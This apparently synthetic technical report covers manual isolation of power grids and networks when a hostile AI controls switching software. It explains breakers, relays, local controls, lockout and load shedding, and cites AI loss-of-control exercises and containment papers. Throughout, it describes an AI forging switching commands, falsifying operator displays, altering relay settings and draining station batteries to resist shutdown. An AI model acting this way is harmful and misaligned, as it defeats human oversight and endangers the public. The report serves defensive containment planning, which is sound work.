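# Isolating a power grid or network by hand when an AI controls the switching systems

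## What isolation is, and which systems command it

Isolation means cutting a region, a sector or a single site off from the rest of a power grid or computer network, so that nothing harmful passes between them. Utilities and network operators routinely do this to make repairs, stop a fault from spreading or contain an intrusion. They do most of it through software. An operator picks a switch on a screen and confirms, and equipment many miles away moves within seconds. This report examines what people could still do by hand if an AI system had taken over that software.

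Suppose the operators of a regional grid decide to disconnect one city from the surrounding grid. Six high-voltage lines join the city to its neighbours, and the operators could normally open all six from the control-room display in a few minutes. But they have reason to think that an AI controls the programs behind the display. They can still send the commands, but they cannot tell whether the commands will reach the switches, whether the switches will stay open, or whether the display will show their true positions. Somebody will have to drive out to check the switches, and probably operate them there.

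No AI has ever taken control of a power grid. The evidence therefore comes from attacks by people (above all the 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies), accidents, official studies and engineering. Recent news includes no closer case. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) compares two events from that summer. AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's turned an obscure German wiki into a message channel, and human saboteurs attacked Germany's power supply by fairly primitive means.

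### How electricity reaches a town

Power stations feed transmission lines, which carry electricity over long distances at high voltage to reduce losses in the wires. The lines end at substations, the fenced yards where transformers lower the voltage. Substations can also hold switching, protection and control equipment, according to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, so most isolation physically happens there. Medium-voltage lines called feeders run from the substations through neighbourhoods, and small transformers near buildings lower the voltage again. A circuit breaker in the substation protects each feeder, according to *How electricity gets to you* by the utility CenterPoint Energy.

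Most local grids connect to others for reliability and trade, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. A line that joins one area to another is a tie line, and an area is separate only when all of its tie lines are open. If five of an area's six tie lines are open, the sixth still joins the two sides into one electrical system, and it may overload because it now carries what the others carried. Once the sixth is open, the area either runs on its own generation, as what engineers call an island, or loses power.

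Isolating part of a power grid involves two kinds of switch. A circuit breaker can interrupt full current, including the very large current of a short circuit. It opens when a relay trips it, when it receives a remote command, or when someone operates it on site. A disconnect switch generally cannot break a heavy current safely, so crews open it only after a breaker has stopped the flow. It leaves a visible gap in the circuit, which a person can check by eye without relying on an instrument or screen.

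A protection relay measures current, voltage or frequency and automatically opens, or trips, its breaker when the reading crosses a limit, far faster than any human could act. Older relays were electromechanical, but most new ones are computers.

A control room monitors and operates substations and other distant equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). SCADA systems collect data from remote field stations and send commands back to them, according to the 2023 security guide from NIST, the US standards institute. On a transmission grid, an energy management system (EMS) usually runs on top of SCADA, and operators use it to analyse the grid and keep it in balance. Both are operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. NIST writes that much of today's OT came from inserting information technology into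 existing physical systems, and that the digital controls often replaced the physical ones. A given site may therefore no longer have a hand control.

The alternative is manual field switching, in which a trained person opens or closes equipment at the site without a remote command. In *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2017 memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, Knake counted 3,300 utilities, 55,000 substations and 200,000 miles of high-voltage line in the United States. He also reported that most experts expected a switch to manual operation there to be difficult, and that some newer systems might not allow it at all. Separating one city would involve far fewer sites, and the work would depend on the number of tie lines and the equipment at their ends.

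### Separating a grid, cutting a network, switching off a site

Talk of "pulling the plug" on an AI tends to run together three actions that involve different equipment and stop different things.

Electrical separation means opening an area's tie lines, which stops power, and disturbances in power, from crossing the boundary. If an AI is switching generators or large loads in one area to upset the whole grid, separation confines the damage to that area. Fibre and radio links still work across the boundary for as long as their equipment has electricity, so an AI on one side can keep sending commands to the other.

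Cutting a computer network stops commands, stolen data and copies of software from passing, but leaves the power on. Machines beyond the cut keep running on their last instructions. In a modern network, too, the operator's screen may be untrustworthy. In a software-defined network (SDN), the switches take their forwarding rules from a central software controller, so whoever holds the controller decides where the traffic goes. Engineers usually configure such equipment through a management network, which is separate from the connections that carry users' traffic, and an intruder may hold that too.

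Switching off a site is meant to stop whatever runs there, such as the data center that hosts the AI. Most writers on AI emergencies have this action in mind. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six rungs. On the fourth rung, the data center's operator shuts the facility down. The fifth is compelled network disconnection, which means reaching many private parties, since one missed path can defeat the effort. On the sixth, a utility or government cuts the site's grid connection, which Colgan and colleagues call at best a weak backstop. In two recent events, data centers that lost the grid kept running on on-site backup power.

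Another episode shows how little grid operators can learn about such a site from their own instruments. On 22 July 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline, and 3.8 gigawatts of demand dropped off the system of PJM Interconnection, the operator for Virginia and other Mid-Atlantic states. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). In a case like this, control room operators see demand drop, but they can't tell from that alone whether the servers stopped or switched to batteries and generators. PJM responded by considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large users to stay connected through brief disturbances, because losing so much load at once is a hazard to the grid.

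The three actions can also work against each other. If the data links to a substation are cut, the control room can no longer monitor it just as someone is about to switch there by hand. If a region separated from the grid contains a data center, the region may keep supplying it with power.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) ranks containment actions from least to most disruptive. They begin with isolating a single facility, move on to cutting networks and shutting down groups of data centers, and end with shutting down power and production. The paper reserves that last step for an imminent loss of human control because it could harm billions of people. Most plans of this type assume that the switches will work when authorities order their use. Colgan and colleagues explicitly exclude general grid security from their scope, and their sixth rung requires a utility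 that can still open its own breakers, so it may fail if an AI controls them.

### Lost control and hostile control

A utility can lose the use of its remote system in two ways. The first is lost control, in which screens freeze, commands have no effect, and field equipment stays as it was. The second is hostile control, in which the system still works but somebody else commands it.

NIST's list of possible OT incidents includes a blocked or delayed flow of information, which can cause loss of view and loss of control. It also includes hostile acts, such as unauthorized changes to commands or alarm thresholds, interference with the systems that protect equipment, and false information sent to operators, either to hide the unauthorized changes or to lead operators to take harmful actions themselves.

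Ordinary outages involve lost control rather than hostile control, which limits how much one can learn from them. Utilities have long experience of storms, failed servers and broken communication lines, and studies of those events give useful figures on travel times, crew sizes and switching speed. But a crew that opens a breaker after a storm can expect it to stay open, and a meter reading that gets through is probably right. Under hostile control, neither assumption is safe. A remote command could close the breaker after the crew leaves, and the display could show six open lines when only five are open. Crews would have to secure each switch against being operated again, check its position by eye and report over a channel the intruder does not control. Because of this extra work, times from ordinary outages are best treated as minimums.

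Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for AI incidents as a whole. An accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction among automated systems, stops once somebody disconnects them, so automatic cut-offs that reset quickly are the right tool. An adversary adapts and works against the response, so each measure has to stay in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. Lifting it early restores the earlier conditions. In that case, a line opened by a field crew has to stay open, perhaps for days, and somebody may have to guard it.

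The same paper says that any cut-off mechanism should fall back to disconnection if an intruder compromises it. That rule is sound for a data link, but it can do much more harm on a power line, where disconnecting for containment may black out the people at the far end.

A crew can sometimes turn hostile control into lost control, which is probably the most useful first step. If the AI's commands come from outside the substation, a technician can block them by physically disconnecting the incoming communication links. The crew can then draw on experience from ordinary outages, although the control room can no longer monitor the substation. This works only if the AI doesn't also control equipment inside the substation.

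### Three assumptions about an AI's reach

Several layers of equipment sit between a control-room screen and a breaker, and an AI might control some of them but not others. One layer is the site gateway, a computer at the edge of a substation that passes messages between the outside network and the devices inside. Three cases cover the range of what an AI might control.

| Case | What the AI holds | What people can still use |
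|---|---|---|
| Control-room case | SCADA and EMS only | The communication networks, and all the equipment at the substations |
| Communications case | Also the networks between sites and the site gateways | Relays, local controls and breakers at the site, and any radio or telephone that shares nothing with the captured networks |
| Device case | Also the relays and controllers beside the equipment | Mechanical parts: breaker mechanisms, disconnect switches, and cables that a person can unplug |

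In the control-room case, staff can cut the captured computers off from the field at a few central points and then telephone instructions to the substations. Isolation is slower in the communications case, because staff may no longer be able to trust telephone calls and technicians have to break the link at every substation that matters. Once they have, the equipment inside should behave normally.

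In the device case, unplugging the outside link does not help much, because the hostile software is already in the relay that trips the breaker and can act without further instruction. The crew has to take the relay out of the circuit and operate the breaker mechanically, which also removes the protection that would have cleared a short circuit. Some physical obstacles make it harder for an AI to get this far. NIST advises, for example, that the key on a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs machinery, should stay in the "Run" position except while engineers are programming the device. How much one AI could control at once is a separate question from what each case would require of the crews.

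### What emergency planners already assume

Planners have begun to take such scenarios seriously, though not yet in engineering detail. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Control of a power grid would be an extreme case of this.

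RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were behind the attack, and that the agents were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide and taking over factories.

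In all four runs, participants questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of such systems, and many thought existing capabilities were insufficient. They wanted a way to shut down particular systems rather than everything, and asked which vulnerable infrastructure they would need to unplug and how best to do it. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the equipment (the device case), in case its software was compromised. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network too, so the government could not rely on normal channels to coordinate.

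The exercise is weak evidence about grids. Each run lasted about two hours, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already got in. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Utility operators and field crews do not appear as a group. The participants' doubts show that people close to national decisions did not know of a workable procedure. Finding out whether utilities have one would require inspecting the equipment and asking the crews.

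## From the control room to the circuit breaker

Six tie lines join the example city to its neighbours. When a control-room operator opens the circuit breaker at the city's end of one of these lines, the command passes through several computers, then through a battery circuit, a coil and a spring, before the current stops. An AI could control any of the computers, so a crew that intervenes closer to the breaker has to trust less software.

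### One command, step by step

The operator selects the breaker on a diagram, chooses "open" and confirms. An AI in the screen software could discard the command, redirect it to another breaker, or show the breaker as open when it is still closed. Nobody can correct this from the same screen, so the operator's alternative is to phone someone at the substation.

A SCADA server turns the operator's click into a coded message for one device at one substation. On a transmission grid, the command often starts in the energy management system (EMS). An AI that controls the server could send correctly formed commands to every breaker the server can reach, without the operator. In the control-room case, staff can stop the hostile commands by unplugging the server from its outgoing links, but this also leaves the control room without readings.

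The message then travels over fibre, microwave radio or a leased telephone line. An AI in this network could block it, change it or send a forged one. Many of the older protocols on such links have no built-in check on who sent a message. Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity in Power Grids*, point out that this makes a forged command look exactly like a real one. Blocking does less direct harm. In March 2019 an attack on the firewalls of sPower, a US renewable power company, interrupted its links across Utah, Wyoming and California for more than 12 hours. Operators lost sight of 500 megawatts of generation, but no customers lost power. A technician can deliberately create much the same condition by unplugging the link at the substation.

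At the substation, the site gateway receives the message and passes it to the device that controls the breaker. The attackers of Ukraine's power companies in 2015 loaded altered firmware, the built-in software of a device, onto gateways of this kind, which kept the control rooms from quickly regaining contact with their substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020). This training exercise is modeled on the Ukrainian attacks but set in a fictional country. In one scenario, a dispatcher loses contact with a substation after intruders alter its gateway, and sends a crew to cut the station's communications by hand until someone has inspected it. A crew facing an AI could do the same, and would want to unplug the gateway from both the equipment inside the station and the outside line.

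After the gateway, the message reaches a bay controller or a protection relay. A bay is the group of equipment that serves one line, and the bay controller is the computer that operates it. In many stations one device serves as both controller and relay. The device checks the command against its own rules and closes a small electrical contact, which turns the command into a current in a wire. An AI inside the device could ignore a genuine command, or open and close the breaker without any command. The crew can bypass the device with a switch wired around it, if the station has one.

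The current comes from the station battery and flows through the trip coil, an electromagnet in the breaker's cabinet. Designers use a battery because a breaker has to open during a fault, when the ordinary supply may have failed. The battery usually powers other equipment too. In the Idaho National Laboratory exercise, it supplies all the control and protective devices, the communications, the breakers and the motors that move the switches, so losing it ends all automatic and remote control of the station. The fictional utility has just installed a computer to manage the battery and improve remote monitoring. In another scenario, intruders use that computer to leave the battery undercharged without the operators seeing a warning, and then open the station's lines. An AI could therefore disable some local controls by letting the battery run down. Recharging a badly depleted battery takes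 up to 24 hours in the exercise. A technician can check the voltage with a hand-held meter and, with the right equipment, connect a portable supply.

When the coil is energised, it releases a latch, and stored energy drives the breaker's contacts apart. A spring usually supplies this energy, although some designs use compressed gas or hydraulic pressure. In common spring designs, closing the breaker also charges the opening spring, so a closed breaker already holds the energy for one opening. The contacts separate inside a chamber of insulating gas or vacuum, which puts out the electric arc between them within a few hundredths of a second. No software acts between the latch and the contacts, so an AI cannot stop the movement once it starts, although it may be able to order the breaker closed again.

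A small switch on the mechanism then sends an "open" signal back up the same chain, and any compromised computer along the way could alter it. Someone at the breaker can read a mechanical flag that the mechanism turns directly. The flag is better evidence than the screen, but it shows the position of the linkage, not of the contacts hidden in their chamber, so a broken linkage could mislead a crew. A disconnect switch has an open gap that the crew can see, which is much more reliable evidence.

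### Ways round the software

Most substations have a selector with two positions, "local" and "remote". In a conventional station, turning it to "local" physically breaks the path that remote commands take and activates the controls at the site, but does not open any breaker or disconnector. Automatic trips from the protection relays usually still get through, though designs differ. On newer equipment, the selector may be only an input to the bay controller, or a button on its screen, and the controller's program rejects remote commands. An AI inside the controller could accept them anyway. The two kinds of selector can look alike from the front, so the crew needs the wiring drawings, preferably on paper.

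With the selector in "local", the simplest way to open the breaker is to use the panel handle, or the pair of push-buttons that replaces it in some stations. On a conventional panel, turning the handle connects the battery straight to the trip coil through wires that bypass the relay, so it works even if the relay has failed or is under someone else's control. It still needs a charged battery and a working coil. Transmission breakers often have a second trip coil on a separate circuit, which can open the breaker if the first coil has burnt out or its fuse has blown, though the handle may be wired to only one of the coils. The person turning the handle usually stands inside the control building, some way from the high-voltage equipment.

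Many breakers also have a mechanical trip, a lever or button that releases the latch directly, which the crew can use if the battery is flat or the wiring is suspect. It requires no electricity, relay or network, so it is the method an AI is least able to prevent. It is also more dangerous for the crew, because whoever uses it stands beside a breaker that is carrying current and bypasses the electrical checks that would block an unsafe opening. One such check blocks the breaker when its insulating gas has leaked, because the chamber might then fail to put out the arc. The crew therefore has to read the gas gauge first and follow the manufacturer's limits on use under load. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, also requires employers to treat metal parts such as breaker housings as live unless an inspection has shown that they are grounded. Where workers could be exposed to an arc, employers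 have to estimate its heat and provide protective clothing to match.

The other purely mechanical option is the disconnect switch, which needs no battery. A worker opens it with a crank or a long handle at its base, after uncoupling the motor if it has one. The crew usually has to stop the current first, because the blades separate in open air, where the current can continue as an arc, destroying the switch and injuring the person below. OSHA requires that any device a worker uses to open a circuit under load be designed to interrupt the current involved. Load-break switches, which utilities use on local distribution lines, can interrupt ordinary load current.

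If the breaker on the tie line won't open by any method, the crew can't simply crank the disconnect open instead. Other crews first have to stop the current by opening the neighbouring breakers in the same substation and the breaker at the far end of the line. The crew can then open the disconnect safely. This works, but it needs more people in more places and may black out customers who don't depend on the tie line.

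### Keeping the breaker open

A single command can close an open breaker again. Utilities already know how to prevent this, because a re-energized line can kill the people working on it. Before a US crew treats a line as dead, OSHA requires the employer to have every switch that could feed it opened, tagged and, if the design allows, disabled. If an automatic or remote control could close one of those switches, the employer must also have that control tagged at the point of control and, if the design allows, disabled. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide to these rules, gives ordinary ways to comply, such as locking or removing a switch handle and setting remote-controlled switches to local control.

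These rules guard against mistakes by colleagues and assume that the control room isn't hostile. A tag at the point of control is often a marker on a SCADA display, which a hostile AI could delete or ignore. In the guide's sequence, the system operator in the control center also disables the automatic reclosers, devices that close a line again after a brief fault. If the operator's console is suspect, the crew has to do this work at the equipment. When a crew has no system operator, OSHA has the employer name one crew member to perform the operator's functions, which is a reasonable model for isolating lines under hostile control.

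Turning the selector to "local" takes seconds and normally leaves the protection working. This is enough in the control-room case, and in the communications case once the technician has unplugged the gateway, but not in the device case if the selector depends on the controller's program.

A crew that doesn't trust the controller can remove the control supply by opening a small switch or pulling the fuses that feed the breaker's coils. An electrical command then can't close the breaker. If the closing and tripping circuits have separate fuses, the crew can remove the closing supply alone, and the relays can still trip the breaker. If both circuits share one supply, removing it also disables protective tripping.

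The crew should open the breaker before removing its tripping supply, because a closed breaker without that supply cannot clear a short circuit. Breakers further back then have to clear it, which takes longer and blacks out a wider area. Once the breaker is open, losing the tripping supply matters much less, unless somebody closes the breaker by hand or the same fuses also feed the relays of neighbouring lines. On spring-operated breakers, the crew may also need to discharge the closing spring, since a charged spring can still close the contacts if someone releases it at the mechanism.

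Workers can often isolate indoor medium-voltage equipment more securely, because the breaker sits on a wheeled carriage and can be withdrawn until it no longer touches the conductors behind it. A close command may still move its contacts, but they are not connected to anything. Large outdoor breakers are bolted to their foundations, so workers isolate them with the disconnect switches on either side. A worker opens the disconnect, cuts the supply to its motor and padlocks the handle. Even if the AI later closes the breaker, no current can cross the open disconnect, and the crew has not had to disable any protection. For a tie line that must stay open for days, an open breaker with a padlocked disconnect beside it is probably best.

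A line isolated this way is not yet safe to touch, because the far end may still be feeding it. Before anyone works on it, OSHA also requires a voltage test and protective grounds, which connect the line to earth. A crew that only wants to keep two areas apart can skip the grounds to save time, as long as everyone treats the line as live.

### Digital substations

Much of this depends on copper wires between the panel, the relay and the breaker, and newer substations have fewer of them. IEC 61850, an international standard for communication inside substations, replaces many single-purpose wires with messages on a data network. According to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues, supervisory messages use the same family of protocols as the internet, while the fastest messages travel directly over local Ethernet. The fast ones include GOOSE messages, which can carry a trip signal from a relay, and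 sampled values, which carry measurements of current and voltage.

Utilities adopt the standard to different degrees. In some stations the relays exchange messages, but each relay still trips its breaker through copper wire, so a crew there can use most of the methods already described. In a fully digital station the relay sends its trip signal as a message to a small computer in a cabinet near the breaker, which energises the coil through the few metres of copper wire that remain. An AI that controlled this computer could ignore the relay's trip message or energise the coil without one.

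In a digital station, even the local controls may not be independent of the network. The panel in the control building may be a touchscreen on a station computer, and pressing "open" on it sends a message across the same network to the same controllers. In the control-room case, the touchscreen should work normally. In the communications case, it should work once the crew has unplugged the gateway, provided that the AI has not already reached the station computer. In the device case, it may be no more reliable than the screen in the control room.

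Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski (2018), in *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems*, assumed that if a grid lost all its communications, local controls would stay in service, including those that use a network within the site. They advised utilities to staff all major substations in that case. Their assumption is sensible when only the long-distance links have failed. If an AI controls devices on the substation's network, staff who arrive there could find that the panel does not carry out their commands.

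Interlocks can cause a similar difficulty without hostile intent. An interlock blocks operations in a dangerous order, such as opening a disconnect while its breaker is closed. Older interlocks use mechanical keys or wired contacts. In a digital station, the bay controllers often exchange their switch positions as messages and calculate whether each operation is allowed. If a position is missing or wrong, the controller can block a correct command, even one entered at the controller itself. Cutting communications inside the station may be enough to cause this. A hand crank may not help immediately either, because on some disconnects an electromagnetic bolt blocks it until the controller releases the bolt.

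Many stations have an override, which may be a physical key or another function of the same software. Once the crew override an interlock, they have to check every position by eye and get the order right themselves, perhaps at night and with no help from the control room. Utilities train switching staff never to override an interlock casually, and a written procedure would have to specify when they may do so.

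IEC 61850 is mainly a standard for how devices describe and exchange data. It leaves each utility to decide how much copper wiring to keep, so no general rule guarantees a crew a hardwired control. The breaker is still a mechanical device, so its mechanical trip normally survives the change to digital control. The trip coil still runs on ordinary electric current, and cautious designers may also keep an emergency push-button wired straight to it, or a control cabinet beside the breaker with a physical selector switch. Each adds wiring and testing, which the utility may have gone digital partly to reduce. A utility could find out cheaply which manual controls it still has by walking through its tie-line substations with the drawings and opening each breaker during planned maintenance with the station network unplugged.

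Human attackers have already used software made for this type of equipment. Industroyer, the program that cut power to part of Kyiv in December 2016, could send commands in several industrial protocols, including IEC 61850, according to Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues. It opened breakers with correctly formatted commands, and monitoring tools that did not understand the protocol could not tell them from an operator's. It also had a component that targeted protection relays.

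### Two US policies on controls outside software

Nuclear regulators faced the problem of untrustworthy control software decades ago, though they worried about defects rather than intruders. A reactor may have several copies of a safety system so that one can fail harmlessly. If all the copies run the same program, one hidden error can disable them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy that, as NRC staff later quoted it, required displays and controls in the main control room for "manual, system-level actuation of critical safety functions". These functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core, prevent an immediate threat to the public.

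The Commission approved an expanded version in May 2023, and the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) explains how its reviewers should apply it. The manual controls must be independent of the digital system and different enough that the same fault is unlikely to affect both. The guidance gives the example of connecting the controls downstream of any equipment the fault could affect. The panel handle wired past the relay follows the same principle. Applicants must also show that operators can perform the manual actions reliably, and operators need approved procedures and training for them.

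This policy is the clearest official demand for a way to bypass software, but it would give only partial protection against an AI. The NRC states that the controls do not have to be hardwired, and an applicant may propose another approach if the plant is as safe overall. A second computer from a different manufacturer might satisfy the policy because it is unlikely to contain the same accidental error, but an intruder could break into both computers. The policy also covers only reactor safety functions, not the breakers that connect a plant or a city to the grid.

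The policy has lasted more than 30 years and still shapes how the NRC reviews digital upgrades, but the rules around it are changing. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adopting a newer edition of the engineering standard for reactor safety systems. In 2026 it proposed its most comprehensive update of plant licensing in decades, with more flexible, performance-based rules. The policy already permits alternatives, and it could become looser in practice if reviewers take the same flexible approach to manual controls.

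For the electricity grid, Congress chose to fund research rather than regulate. The idea came from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on the bill of that name, argued that the attack could have been worse and noted that Ukraine relied more on manual technology to run its grid than most American utilities did. Senators had introduced the first version of the bill in 2016. The 2017 version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-246*, directed the government to evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical systems, and expressly listed "analog and nondigital control systems" and "physical controls" among those ways.

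The Act became law in December 2019 as Section 5726 of the annual defense bill. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, it required a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, with energy companies and equipment makers as partners, and a working group to develop a national engineering strategy. The bill that the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources sent forward in 2019 authorised $11.5 million for this work. Companies could choose whether to take part, and the bill did not give any agency the power to issue new regulations.

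The main results on the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* page are general documents about design and security. The task force produced a national strategy for building cybersecurity into engineering from the start, a searchable collection of more than 75 security standards, a model layout for electric utilities' control networks, and a list of 20 categories of weakness in industrial control systems. These may help utilities keep intruders out, but none is a study of analog or manual devices. The page lists the programme's final report as "coming soon". The Act began with the observation that hand controls had helped Ukraine, but its published results do not specify which ones American utilities should keep.

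### Each method in the three cases

The station's age and design therefore affect what a crew can rely on at a given breaker as much as which systems the AI can reach. The table assumes that the breaker is in good condition and a trained crew is on site.

| Way of opening the breaker | Battery needed? | Control-room case | Communications case | Device case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command from the control-room screen | Yes | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
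| Touchscreen or computer panel at the site | Yes | Works, with the selector in local | Should work once the crew has unplugged the gateway | Unreliable, because the command passes through suspect devices |
| Panel handle wired past the relay | Yes | Works | Works | Works if the battery is charged and the wiring really bypasses the relay |
| Mechanical trip on the breaker | No | Works, but puts a person beside live equipment | Same | Same; often the last way to open this breaker |
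| Hand-operated disconnect switch | No | Only after a breaker has stopped the current, unless built to break load | Same | Same, and the crew may first have to release an electronic lock |

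## Protection relays and keeping a separated area alive

Opening and padlocking the city's six tie lines stops power from crossing the boundary, but it doesn't keep the city supplied. Once the last line opens, the power stations inside the boundary have to produce almost exactly what the city consumes. If they fall well short, the city can go dark before the crew at the last substation has reported the line open. The Baltic states kept their lights on when they left the Russian-run grid as planned in February 2025, but Italy had a blackout after it was accidentally separated from its neighbours' grids in 2003.

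### How fast the frequency falls

North American grids run on alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Most other countries use 50 Hz. The large generators on a grid all spin in step with this frequency. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow and the frequency falls. Engineers call this stored energy inertia. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, compare the effect to a car that slows when the driver eases off the gas pedal. Inertia can make up for missing power for only a few seconds.

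A short formula gives the initial rate of the fall:

df/dt = −f0·ΔP / (2·H·S)

Here df/dt is the rate of change of frequency, in hertz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is the shortfall (demand minus generation), in megawatts. S is the combined rating of the generators running in the area, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which the reader can treat as megawatts here. H is the inertia constant, in seconds. It equals the energy stored in the machines at normal speed divided by S, which is how long they could deliver their full rating from stored energy alone. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning object depends on the square of its speed. If the area has a surplus, ΔP is negative and the frequency rises.

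Suppose the city uses 1,000 megawatts. Its own generators have a combined rating of 1,000 MVA and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, but they are producing only 900 megawatts when the last tie line opens. The shortfall is 100 megawatts, or 10%. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 100 / (2 × 4 × 1,000) = 0.75 Hz per second. At that rate, it reaches 59.3 Hz in about 0.9 seconds.

| Shortfall | Initial fall | Time to 59.5 Hz | Time to 59.3 Hz |
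|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 Hz per second | 1.3 s | 1.9 s |
| 10% | 0.75 Hz per second | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 25% | 1.9 Hz per second | 0.3 s | 0.4 s |

The formula treats the whole area as one spinning mass with one frequency, and it describes only the start of the frequency drop. Within seconds the drop becomes less steep, because the governors, which control the flow of steam or water into the turbines, open their valves further, and motors around the city draw a little less power as they slow. But an area with half the inertia loses frequency twice as fast.

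Crews can open the lines, but phoning a substation is too slow to disconnect 100 megawatts of customers in under a second. Only automatic devices with settings chosen in advance can balance supply and demand in the area in time.

### Shedding customers automatically

The main device for keeping a separated area alive is the underfrequency relay, used in a scheme called underfrequency load shedding (UFLS). The scheme needs no communication link because every substation in the area can measure the same falling frequency on its own wires.

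The sequence starts when the frequency drops below a relay's threshold. According to Denholm and colleagues, the first threshold is 59.5 Hz in most of the United States and 59.3 Hz in Texas. The relay waits briefly to avoid reacting to a momentary dip, then trips a feeder's breaker, which cuts power to the customers on that feeder. In the settings that *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) takes from the US standard, the wait lasts 200 milliseconds and tripping takes another 100. If the frequency keeps falling, relays with lower thresholds disconnect more blocks of customers until generation can supply the rest. Normally the disconnected feeders stay off until an operator decides the area can supply them again.

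In one simulation, *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) imposed a 25% imbalance on a test grid. The first load-shedding stage acted just below 59.5 Hz and the second near 59.3 Hz. This stopped the fall in frequency, so the third stage, which covered more critical customers, wasn't needed. But the margin for delay is small. With a 25% shortfall in the example city, the frequency would drop more than half a hertz further during the 300 milliseconds of waiting and tripping. *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks* (2025) found that beyond a certain delay, the simulated grid became unstable before load shedding could act.

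The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability rules for the continent's main grids, sets the requirements for these schemes. Its *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* standard requires planners to identify areas that might become islands and design for a shortfall of up to 25% in each. Their simulations have to show the frequency settling between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz, or at least staying within set limits for a minute, and they have to repeat the assessment at least every five years. A boundary that officials draw in an emergency may not match any island the planners studied, and most of the feeders with underfrequency relays might then be outside the separated area.

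### Relays that an intruder could change

UFLS should work in the control-room case, and also in the communications case if the AI has not used the networks to log in to the relays. In the device case, the AI may have changed the thresholds or turned UFLS off, and nobody would notice until the frequency fell.

Software cannot change the settings of an older, electromechanical underfrequency relay, because the relay has no processor or network port and a technician has to open its case to adjust it. These relays also drift with age, need regular testing and leave no detailed record of what they did. Newer, digital relays are usually better. They calculate the frequency from many measurements a second, often combine this with other protective functions in the same box, and can report their own faults. But their settings are stored in files that engineers at many utilities can read and replace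 from an office, so one intrusion could change a large number of relays in the same way.

NERC's *Severe Impact Resilience* (2012) examines how utilities could keep operating after a catastrophe, including a scenario in which intruders take operating control of parts of the grid. If a utility suspects a cyberattack, the study recommends comparing the settings in the field with the copies at the main office. Against an AI, the office copy would have to be one the AI could not edit, such as a printout or an offline disk. A compromised relay might also report its old settings while using new ones. A technician can check for this by feeding the relay an artificial low-frequency voltage from a portable test set and seeing whether its trip contact closes, but this takes time at every relay.

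The study also suggests preparing a way to stop two-way data traffic inside substations, so that relays can still send readings out but nobody can log in to them remotely. This would leave the protection working and block later changes. It is most useful before an intruder has reached the relays.

### The 2016 attack on Kyiv

Industroyer, the malware that also targeted protection relays, cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv at 23:53 on 17 December 2016. UNIAN's *Serious power failure reported in Kyiv region over weekend, reasons named* cites figures from Ukrenergo, the national grid company, which put the losses at 144.9 megawatts of demand in one distribution company's area and 58 megawatts in another's. A pumped-storage power plant also lost the supply for its own equipment.

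Staff at Ukrenergo, Ukraine's national grid company, switched the equipment to manual control, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished within an hour and a quarter, according to the company's acting head, quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), an analysis by a US industrial security company, explains that the malware kept repeating its command to open, which held the breakers open even if operators tried to close them remotely. Manual control was therefore the right response. Ukrenergo then moved all its automated facilities to local control until the official investigation ended, because it no longer trusted the system.

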